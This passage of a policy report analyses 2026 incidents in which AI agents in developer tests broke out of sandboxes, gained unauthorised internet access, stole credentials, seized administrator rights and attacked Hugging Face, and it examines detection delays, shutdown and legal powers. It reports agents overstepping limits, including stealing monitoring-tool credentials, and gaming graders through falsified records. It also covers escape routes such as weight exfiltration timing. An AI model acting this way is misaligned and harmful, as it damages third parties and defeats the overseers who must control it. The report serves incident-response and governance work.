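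Going from one agent to 50 takes more than five doublings, so the group grew at roughly the pace of the fastest replication tests. But these agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI had started all of them on its own computers, and they only had to find each other. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could therefore face a large cooperating group before any agent has obtained a new chip, though the developer could also switch the whole group off.

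Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary, which dates the first to 02:28 on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours later. The agents spent the first 50 of those hours outside Hugging Face. They took over a customer's program at Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack and searched for passwords that people had left in public. On 10 July they found, in a public dataset, 14 valid Hugging Face access tokens, which work much like passwords.

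The remaining 58 hours began early on a Saturday:

- At 04:38 on 11 July, one of Hugging Face's machines opened a dataset that an agent had rigged, and returned its own secret settings. The agents posted the credentials on their message board 26 minutes later.
- At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face machine.
- At 19:53, an agent gained full control of the underlying server, by noze's account.
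- At 22:43, a stolen credential gave the agents administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages together. OpenAI puts this step closer to midnight.
- At 22:59 on 12 July, the agents connected their outside base to Hugging Face's private network, and within two hours they had downloaded source code.

OpenAI's figure of "under 13 hours" covers the time from the first command to control at several levels across the clusters. The times in noze's summary imply that the agents took only about six and a half hours to first gain administrative access to more than one cluster.

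A configuration error at Hugging Face made this possible. According to noze, it gave unlimited rights to the shared account whose credential was stolen. The same agents might have taken days on a better-configured network, or got no further. So the 13 hours are an example of how fast agents can exploit this common kind of weakness, not a typical time for taking over a company.

Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the agents' 17,600 actions achieved nothing. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents carried out 7,677 of the recovered actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. At that pace, an attacker can fail many times before a human team has finished discussing the first failure.

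### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on Monday 13 July, when its security team cut the agents' network access. The following Thursday, the company disclosed that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", after the agents had spread through its clusters over a weekend. Detection and containment together took about 58 hours, measured from the first stolen secrets to the last recorded action.

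Warnings were already available for much of that time. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack while it was happening. But nobody raised the priority of the alerts or linked them, so the company didn't see that it was under a single large attack. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually linked them.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. If staff had been paged soon after the first command on Saturday afternoon, they could have started responding before the agents had control of the clusters. The change helps only if the software rates the signal as severe, which it failed to do in July.

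Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to understand the attack, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial AI models it tried refused to process the attackers' commands, as their safety filters didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

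Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. By 16 July it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. At that point it could say that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but not which model they used or who operated them. Like the "no-regret" measures in RAND's exercise, these steps didn't have to wait for attribution.

But as the victim, Hugging Face could secure only its own systems. It could not switch off the agents' model, which was still running at OpenAI. Stopping the attack at its source required identifying where it came from, which took another week.

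The number of agents had also begun to fall before Hugging Face acted. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The recovered actions dropped by about half that day and by more than two-thirds the next. So the 58 hours partly reflect an attack that was already shrinking on its own. If OpenAI's runs had been longer, Hugging Face's security team might have faced several hundred active agents on the Monday.

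### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI read about its own agents' attack on Hugging Face at about the same time as everyone else. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

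Reuters gave a somewhat different account, carried in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. It cites the co-founder of Hugging Face and people familiar with the investigation, who say the companies first communicated on or around 20 July, after the FBI had heard about the attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them.

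OpenAI found the answer through an alert about a different attack. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Agents in another ExploitGym run were attacking OpenAI's own research network. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

The agents gained more access during those hours. By 14:43 they had stolen credentials and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 15:59 they broke out of their container, the isolated space in which the package server ran, and took control of the machine it ran on. They created an administrator account at 16:48, and responders deleted it about eight hours later.

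Some of these agents found signing keys and attack code that agents from the Hugging Face attack had left in a readable part of the package server. They ran on a different model from the one that had led that attack, but the keys and code still worked six days later, and the agents could use them to make themselves administrators again. Gruetzemacher had warned about leftovers of this kind, though in his example an agent planted them deliberately. The July agents seem simply to have left theirs behind.

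The attack on Hugging Face was traced to the agents on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators had found that the agents stored files in an account at another company, and that the files included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack it was investigating. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

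Neither company had been able to solve the case alone. OpenAI had the stolen credentials but didn't connect them with the attack, while Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found that name. If Hugging Face found it before OpenAI's first enquiry, sharing evidence directly could have saved about three days.

For those few days, the public knew that unidentified AI agents had carried out an attack, and no government appears to have treated it as an international emergency. Schneier argues that the attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had been responsible. RAND's players had responded in much the same way to their fictional attack. This suggests that a week of uncertainty would matter more if the damage were worse or the suspects more hostile.

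OpenAI, by contrast, identified the source quickly. Responders traced the alert of 19 July to ExploitGym, and in June they had traced an earlier alert to the same test. A developer can look up which of its own runs is behind a suspicious command, but an outside victim sees only a machine at some cloud company. Victims therefore have good reason to contact AI developers early, even when they have no particular suspect.

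OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find and stop the last related model, even though it was running on the company's own computers. The runs that were doing the damage had ended much sooner. On 20 July responders disabled 311 message-board repositories on the package server and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. It then found one more version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

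### The warnings before July

OpenAI's detection delay depends heavily on the starting point. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert came eleven and a half days later, on 19 July. But staff had seen related behaviour several times before then.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to break into the package server because its task depended on files it couldn't reach. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used the server to get onto the internet. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access around the same time.

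In late June, the monitoring worked quickly. At 20:15 on 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test made themselves administrators of the package server. An alert followed on 27 June, at most about 28 hours later, after a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network for open connections. Responders identified the test responsible and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't have to stop the test.

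Two days later, the agents ran their own programs on the server and overloaded it, so that it went down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered how much control the agents had gained, took the server offline on 5 July and started a rebuilt one early the next morning. They fixed the flaws the agents had used and told JFrog, the server's maker, about one that nobody had known of. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 that night, agents got back on the internet through another weakness.

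The decisive delay in June was in deciding to stop the test. OpenAI had detected the agents within about a day and knew which test they came from, but it let the test run for another week. A better sensor would only have given the responders information they already had. A rule requiring them to stop the test might have helped a great deal, because the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

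It might also have failed. OpenAI did stop the agents on 5 July, but it then restarted the tests with the known holes closed, which gave new agents a chance to find others. Somebody would have had to recognise that the agents' behaviour was the problem to prevent the attack. OpenAI concedes that the leaders of incident response didn't realise at the time how important the message board was, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

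OpenAI has since changed both steps. Software now checks the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when it finds something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On that schedule, staff would have paused the activity on 19 July by about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets.

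OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and learning what to look for, and another agent may not write down its plans so plainly. The 30-minute rule for pausing seems more important to me, because it reverses the default that failed in June.

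### Cases that came to light later

Outsiders discovered some of the OpenAI agents' activity months after it happened. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found traces of it in September, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The traces show agents taking over two Hugging Face user accounts and sending oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Other researchers who examined the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

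OpenAI responded that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face what Wiedermann-Moeller found. OpenAI's August report describes an agent using someone else's access token that day to look for a file. The researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. If they are right, about four months passed before anyone recognised that part of the activity, even though OpenAI spent weeks of that time reviewing its agents' records.

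A similar delay occurred with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to two people cited by The Straits Times, OpenAI's staff realised that their AI was behind malicious activity there only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. A company may therefore think it has reconstructed an incident when it is still missing some of the victims.

Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the announcement. In one of the cases, a model published a malicious software package. The package was removed within about an hour, which was fast by the standards of 2026, but by then it had run on 15 systems.

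In Australia, an agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. Those 84 days include discovering the access, investigating it and telling the government, so they are an upper limit on the detection delay. A legal deadline that started at discovery might have shortened only the time taken to tell the government. The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident during its own tests, between 25 and 28 July, so developers aren't the only organisations that have to watch their agents.

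The response was faster in September, with an incident reported within five days rather than several months. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September. But the agent got out two months after OpenAI had begun to tighten its network controls, so prevention had not yet improved.

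The table gives the Hugging Face intrusion twice because the two companies' clocks started and stopped at different times.

| Incident | First unauthorised action | Noticed | Stopped | Traced to the developer | Notice to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of OpenAI's package server | 8 May | About 26 May; alert on 27 June | 5 July | 27 June | JFrog, 6 July |
| Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | September, by an outside researcher | — | September | Hugging Face, September |
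| Hugging Face intrusion: the victim's clock | 11 July, 04:38 | By 13 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | 20 July | Law enforcement, by 16 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion: OpenAI's clock | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | From 19 July, 17:37 | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April (the earliest) | By 30 July, in a review of past runs | One package, after about an hour | By 30 July | Public, 30 July |
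| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | — | — | Australian government, 10 September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Public, by 25 September |

The next incident could take more or less time to detect and stop than these did. It may take longer because the table can include only agents that somebody eventually caught. The agents at OpenAI were also conspicuous, since they scanned the network, overloaded a server and wrote more than 70,000 messages and files. They tried to deceive the software that graded their work, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. But OpenAI saw little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. An agent trying to hide from people would presumably take longer to find.

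But several of these incidents happened in tests and training runs with fewer safeguards than commercial products have. OpenAI ran a review system from its coding product on records of the July attack, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face have tightened their alerts. The delays of summer 2026 are probably typical of companies that didn't expect this kind of attack, and future delays should be shorter now that companies do.

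### Did any model weights leave a developer's control?

No model weights are known to have left a developer's control in any of these incidents. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any agent copying weights out of the company, though it doesn't explicitly rule it out. News reports often say that the agents "escaped", meaning that they got out of a sandbox. In the terms used here, the agents were out of control but had not escaped, because the models kept running on their developers' computers.

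In the Hugging Face attack, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, but none of those machines is known to have held the model. Many held a small program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped its runs on the Saturday evening, these programs would have kept checking but received no new instructions.

The incidents give real times for the responders' steps but only for the agents' first few. After OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, the agents took at most a day to reach the internet, a little over a day more to run commands on an outside machine and another two days to get into Hugging Face. None is known to have moved its weights, found chips to run them on or started a second copy. The time to entrenchment, T, still has to come from the replication tests and from estimates of how long it takes to obtain compute.

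The agents also had little reason to try. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, while Hugging Face believed that they wanted the answers. Neither goal required a copy outside OpenAI. Fortune reports that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, they asked for it to be simulated rather than carried out. An agent with other aims could have used the same 58 hours to do more harm.

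The closest real test of how much time there would be to stop an escape came on the afternoon of 19 July, when the agents had administrative control over part of OpenAI's research network and a large collection of its secrets. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those secrets would have given access to the model weights, but it had locked down the weights by 23 July and began replacing the encryption keys that protect them. If the agents had looked for their own weights and gained access to them, they could have started sending them out while responders were still investigating the first alert. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, and the responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

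## How quickly can developers and cloud providers cut an agent off?

If an agent's model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop the agent within minutes once somebody gives the order. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account about as quickly. In the incidents of 2026, companies took far longer to notice the agents, trace them to a particular test and decide what to do.

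Four kinds of company could help, and each controls something different. The times in the table come from the incidents of 2026.

| Who | What they can cut off | Legal basis | Shortest documented time | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own runs and customers' access to its model | Ownership; terms of service | 5.5 hours from alert to first stopped runs (OpenAI) | Weights on other people's machines |
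| Cloud provider | An account and the machines it rents | Contract with the customer | No figure | Rival clouds and private hardware |
| Operator of the attacked system | Stolen passwords and infected machines | Ownership | 58 hours, including detection (Hugging Face) | The agent's model |
| Registry or hosting service | A software package, file or web address | Terms of service | About an hour, for a malicious package | Copies that people have already downloaded |

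Developers and cloud providers don't normally need a court order to cut an agent off. A cloud provider's contract usually lets it suspend a customer who attacks others, and the provider doesn't have to show that an AI is responsible. These companies also hold the logs, so they can check a suspicion and act on it without asking anyone else for data.

### Stopping a run and withdrawing a model

A developer can stop its own tests most easily, because it has no customer to consult or compensate. It can also close the account of a customer whose agent misbehaves, if that agent calls a model on the developer's servers. Neither power helps against an agent that has its own copy of the weights elsewhere.

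Shutting down an agent can take days from the first step to the last. In July, OpenAI began stopping the runs within hours of the alert, ended all training and use of the main model six days after the alert, and shut down the last related version four days later. Stopping an agent's run ends any attack it is carrying out, but a forgotten version of the same model might cause the same problem again.

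Part of the delay probably arose because responders had no single way to halt everything. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still building tools to find and stop test runs across the whole company by type of agent, test or workload. It was also developing a system that ends a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. That system would help a lot at weekends, and a needless stop would waste little more than some computing time.

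If OpenAI meets its new target of pausing suspicious activity within about an hour, it could interrupt the transfer of a terabyte of weights at 1 gigabit per second, but not at 10. Developers can give themselves more time by limiting outgoing traffic. If the machines that hold the weights could send only 100 megabits per second in total, the same transfer would take 22 hours.

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave similar advice together with the intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order tells them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They advise developers to monitor the channels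 through which an agent could copy its weights, and to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". They also advise developers to write down in advance how they will respond to particular situations, and to automate enforcement.

A written policy might have led OpenAI to stop its test in June, but only if whoever wrote it had foreseen agents using a package server as a message board. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies to cover failures of the monitoring system and tampering with it, as well as misbehaviour by agents. On 19 July the agents stole credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. This suggestion depends less on foresight, because a developer that stops its runs whenever the monitor stops working doesn't first have to work out what the agents are doing.

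The agencies' definition of an incident covers only "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes an agent hijacked through an attacker's planted instructions. The distinction may be useful in a later report, but responders can't always tell the two apart in the first hour, and the same switch stops both.

### What a cloud provider can see

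A cloud provider knows which account rents a machine, how that account pays and roughly how much data goes in and out. It usually doesn't look at what the customer's programs are doing, and customers with confidential data wouldn't want it to.

The July attack shows why it can be difficult to cut an agent off. The agents used a Modal customer's program as a base, and it accepted requests from anyone without a login. They ran their first command there on 9 July and were still using it on 12 July. Modal has confirmed that the agents didn't compromise its own platform, which suggests one reason it would have been hard for Modal to notice them. The program belonged to CyberGym, a test of hacking skills, so some strange commands were presumably normal. If Modal had suspended the account, it would also have cut off the customer, who was a victim of the attack.

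Suspension would have deprived the agents of a useful base but left their model running at OpenAI. They also used other routes, storing files in somebody's account at another company from 9 to 13 July and sending requests through a website-testing service and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. They passed commands to the infected machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Each company could have closed one of these routes, but each saw only some slightly odd use of its own service.

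Providers can reasonably fear suspending the wrong customer. Suppose that 100,000 customers rent AI chips from a provider and one of them is an escaped agent. A detector that always catches the agent but wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate customers would produce about 101 alerts, 100 of them false. Automatically suspending all 101 accounts would stop the agent but also interrupt 100 legitimate customers.

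A provider could block an account's outgoing traffic while someone investigates, which would usually disrupt the customer less than a full suspension. The block would keep an agent from copying itself elsewhere and preserve evidence that a hasty deletion would destroy. But many legitimate programs need the internet to work at all, so for some customers a block would be almost as disruptive as a suspension.

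### Cloud providers as a point of control

The idea that cloud providers should help police AI is older than these incidents. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules. It examined three ways of checking on customers: verifying their identity, classifying their workloads (identifying what kind of computing they do) and adding up how much compute they use.

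These checks suit the oversight of frontier AI, which is what Heim and colleagues had in mind. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but running a copy of Kimi K3 takes 16, so a provider that looked only for very large customers would miss it. Classifying the workload might not help either, because an escaped agent and an ordinary company's chatbot both run a finished model and could look much the same from outside. The checks would work better against an agent trying to run thousands of copies with one provider.

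In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Even a strict rule would do little against stolen accounts, and an agent with a human helper could use the helper's identity. The rule would help most after investigators discovered an agent, when they could look for other accounts in the same name.

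### When several companies have to act

One company's speed matters less once an agent has copies at several providers. If there are n providers, and each acts in time with probability r, the chance that all of them do is

rⁿ

assuming that they act independently. With ten providers that are each 95 per cent reliable, the chance is about 60 per cent. If each is 80 per cent reliable, it falls to 11 per cent. A shared alert would raise these odds, because the providers would no longer each have to discover the agent for themselves.

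The industry has promised more cooperation but, judging by its public statements, has not set up anything like a joint emergency line. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August calling for a global effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The signatories include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. According to Sostav's *OpenAI и Google объединились для борьбы с кибератаками*, a Russian news report, the letter asks AI developers to make their agents' actions traceable and to share what they learn about continuous monitoring. The letter doesn't propose new regulation.

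Companies can share lessons more easily than they can warn each other about a specific suspicious account in the middle of the night. A warning requires a contact who will answer and some confidence that the other company won't ignore or leak it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. Such a channel would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

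Contracts could settle some of this beforehand. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop in May saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and each supplier's duties. They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Responders may have to revoke the agent's permissions at every company that granted them.

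After the July attack, Hugging Face called for mandatory disclosure of agents' action records, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). These records would speed up attribution, because a victim could compare the attacker's actions with a developer's logs. They would help less with containment unless the developer shared them during the attack.

In late August, Info-Tech Research Group listed new features that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had added to their products for discovering agents and managing how they run. These should help customers supervise agents they have chosen to use, but an agent that had rented a bare machine under a false name could leave them off.

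### What the victim can do

The operator of an attacked system can revoke stolen passwords, disconnect machines and rebuild them without knowing whose agent it is, as Hugging Face did, but it is hard to do this before the agent moves to another system.

Recent attacks by criminals using AI agents give an idea of the pace. CISA warns in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that such tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets with familiar techniques. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

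People take longer than that to decide. "An alert can arrive in seconds," Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), but the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour." An attacker who needs eight minutes would have finished long before then. CISA's remedy is to designate in advance the people who may order containment. This takes almost no effort, and a duty officer with that authority could save most of the hour.

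Roth would rather give attackers less to reach by removing every service, password and connection that an organisation doesn't need. This work is slow and dull, but it slows an agent down even when no one is watching. The current tools also sacrifice stealth for speed, so defenders have a better chance of catching them with decoy machines and similar traps. An agent could slow down to avoid detection, which would give responders more time but make it harder for them to notice it.

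Automatic shutdown is an alternative to waiting for a human decision. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* quotes Nitin Pillai, whose company Appgate is developing a "kill switch" that would quarantine agents when they behave abnormally. Pillai says organisations often can't disable a compromised agent quickly. He has a commercial interest in this problem, but he also accepts that people might have to stay in charge of the most critical systems, where a false alarm could do real harm.

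Revoking a password may not be enough either. The agents that found OpenAI's signing key on 19 July could use it to make a new administrator pass whenever they needed one, so cancelling the old passes would not have kept them out for long.

### Taking things off the internet

Package registries and hosting services can act fastest, because removing a package or a file takes one command and affects few other people. But removing the malicious package that an Anthropic model published did not help the 15 systems that had already run it. Web addresses can take longer to shut down if the organisation that manages them wants a court order first, as some did with Conficker.

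Downloaded copies are a much more serious problem when the file is a set of model weights. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers describe them as "guardrail-free". People and programs downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days, or about 30,000 times an hour. Many of these were probably repeat downloads, and most of the models may be too weak to matter here. Still, if a host took an hour to remove a dangerous model, people could already have downloaded thousands of copies.

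### Would companies act without being told to?

Companies have good reasons to stop an agent that is damaging their own systems. Hugging Face cut the attackers off without waiting for an order, and it announced the attack within days. Cloud providers also lose money and goodwill when thieves run up bills on a customer's account.

If an escaped agent pays its bills, a cloud provider could easily put off investigating it for a week, even if nobody decided to hide anything. At the prices used earlier, one copy of Kimi K3 would bring the provider about $53,000 a month, and nobody would complain until the agent harmed someone. The provider would have to investigate a good customer on slight evidence, and might lose that customer if its suspicion was wrong.

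AI developers have different reasons to hesitate. Stopping a test delays research, and announcing an incident can worry customers and investors. Fortune (2026) reports that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, even though both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. They were evidently willing to accept some of these drawbacks. But both pauses came after the incidents were public, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do about an incident known only to its own staff.

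Voluntary promises have also proved easy to change. Shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, a Future of Life Institute review found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The incidents have since led companies to adopt stricter measures, but these are mostly voluntary too.

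An executive of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or tests. He counts over 80. About half of the incidents affected somebody outside the company. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip that went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

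His count is hard to check, and his company sells security services to possible victims. The long delays also don't show that anyone kept quiet on purpose. Nobody can report a tip they haven't noticed, and a company may need weeks to confirm what an agent did months ago. Better monitoring would shorten these unintentional delays, but only a duty or a strong incentive to report would shorten deliberate ones. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a delay was deliberate.

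The record gives most reason to expect a quick cutoff when an agent is conspicuous and is harming the company that notices it, and much less when the harm falls on somebody else. Even inside OpenAI, staff took the misused package server offline only after the agents had overloaded it. A cloud provider hosting an inconspicuous, paying agent may never see such an obvious sign, and would probably act only after a victim or another company sent it the evidence.

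## What can governments do, and would they have to do it within hours?

A government can get an AI model withdrawn within hours if one company controls the model and obeys the order. The US government did so in June 2026. Copies on other people's machines would be much harder to stop. The laws most likely to apply in the European Union and the United Kingdom were written for other problems.

### The order of 12 June

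At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department told the company to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Within hours, Claude's landing page showed one of them as unavailable (Miami Herald, *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*).

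This is good evidence that an order can be carried out quickly when a single company can switch the model off, but weaker evidence about the rest of a response. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order, so outsiders can't check how long officials took to decide. Export controls also govern who may use a technology, so they don't fit well with an agent that has no authorized user.

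Acting this quickly had drawbacks. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka complains in its commentary *The Off Switch* that Anthropic got no chance to fix the problem and no formal findings to contest. It also describes the notice as verbal, but the other accounts describe a letter. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic suggested that the order might be a misunderstanding over security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law.

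### Five jobs for governments

Companies can't force a rival to act or order a national shutdown. The table lists what governments could do and the powers they might use. The times are rough estimates, except the one for the June order.

| Job | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel an unwilling company | Export controls, in some cases | AI Act, for companies that supply models | Emergency regulations | Hours in June 2026; otherwise probably days or longer |
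| Coordinate many companies | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary | Mostly voluntary | Hours if officials already have the contacts |
| Warn operators of critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity agency (CISA) | National cybersecurity agencies | National Cyber Security Centre | Hours |
| Ask other states to act | Diplomacy and police contacts | The same | The same | Minutes to ask; days or longer for a reluctant state |
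| Order a wide shutdown | President's wartime powers over communications | Member states' own powers | Emergency regulations | Untested for an AI agent |

Officials need no special power to send a warning or telephone another government. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, member countries keep a contact available around the clock, although the purpose is to help with criminal investigations. The other government still needs its own legal power to stop a machine. Gruetzemacher points out that the alternative to coordinating with that country is to violate its sovereignty.

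Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. The Commission could use this power on a developer whose model has a dangerous flaw, but the power is poorly suited to a cloud provider that has unknowingly rented chips to an agent. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act provides no coherent way to coordinate a response across borders.

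To order the widest shutdowns, the US president could use the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the closure of communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers would have to decide whether a runaway AI counts as a threat of war, which would be easier to do before an incident.

#### The gap in UK powers

In the United Kingdom, ministers can make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 before Parliament votes on them. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could therefore act quickly in principle, but someone would first have to draft the regulations and decide which machines they should cover. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes how British departments once kept a "War Book" of checklists and instructions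 for such emergencies. The government abandoned the practice in 2004.

Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The report proposed emergency powers to fill the gap. Gruetzemacher cites 2026 work for the same think tank in which Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone examined gaps in the government's governance of loss of control.

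Ministers have been more relaxed. In March 2026 the UK's AI minister said the national body that tests AI models needs no further statutory powers, because the government can regulate quickly if things go wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). When a member of Parliament asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, Narayan acknowledged in a written answer that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to the AI Security Institute's research (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

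The UK Parliament rushed through the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, passing it six days after the government introduced the bill. In that time, an agent that doubled its copies daily could go from one copy to 64 if it found enough chips.

A British order might also reach fewer machines than ministers expect. Amro Awad of the University of Oxford and his colleagues found that foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the large computing facilities in Britain. Police could unplug a server in Slough, but they would probably need the foreign company's help to suspend one account and leave the others running.

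### What lawmakers have proposed since July

Several American proposals would create a power to shut down dangerous AI systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. The best known is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

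Under the bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before issuing an order. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

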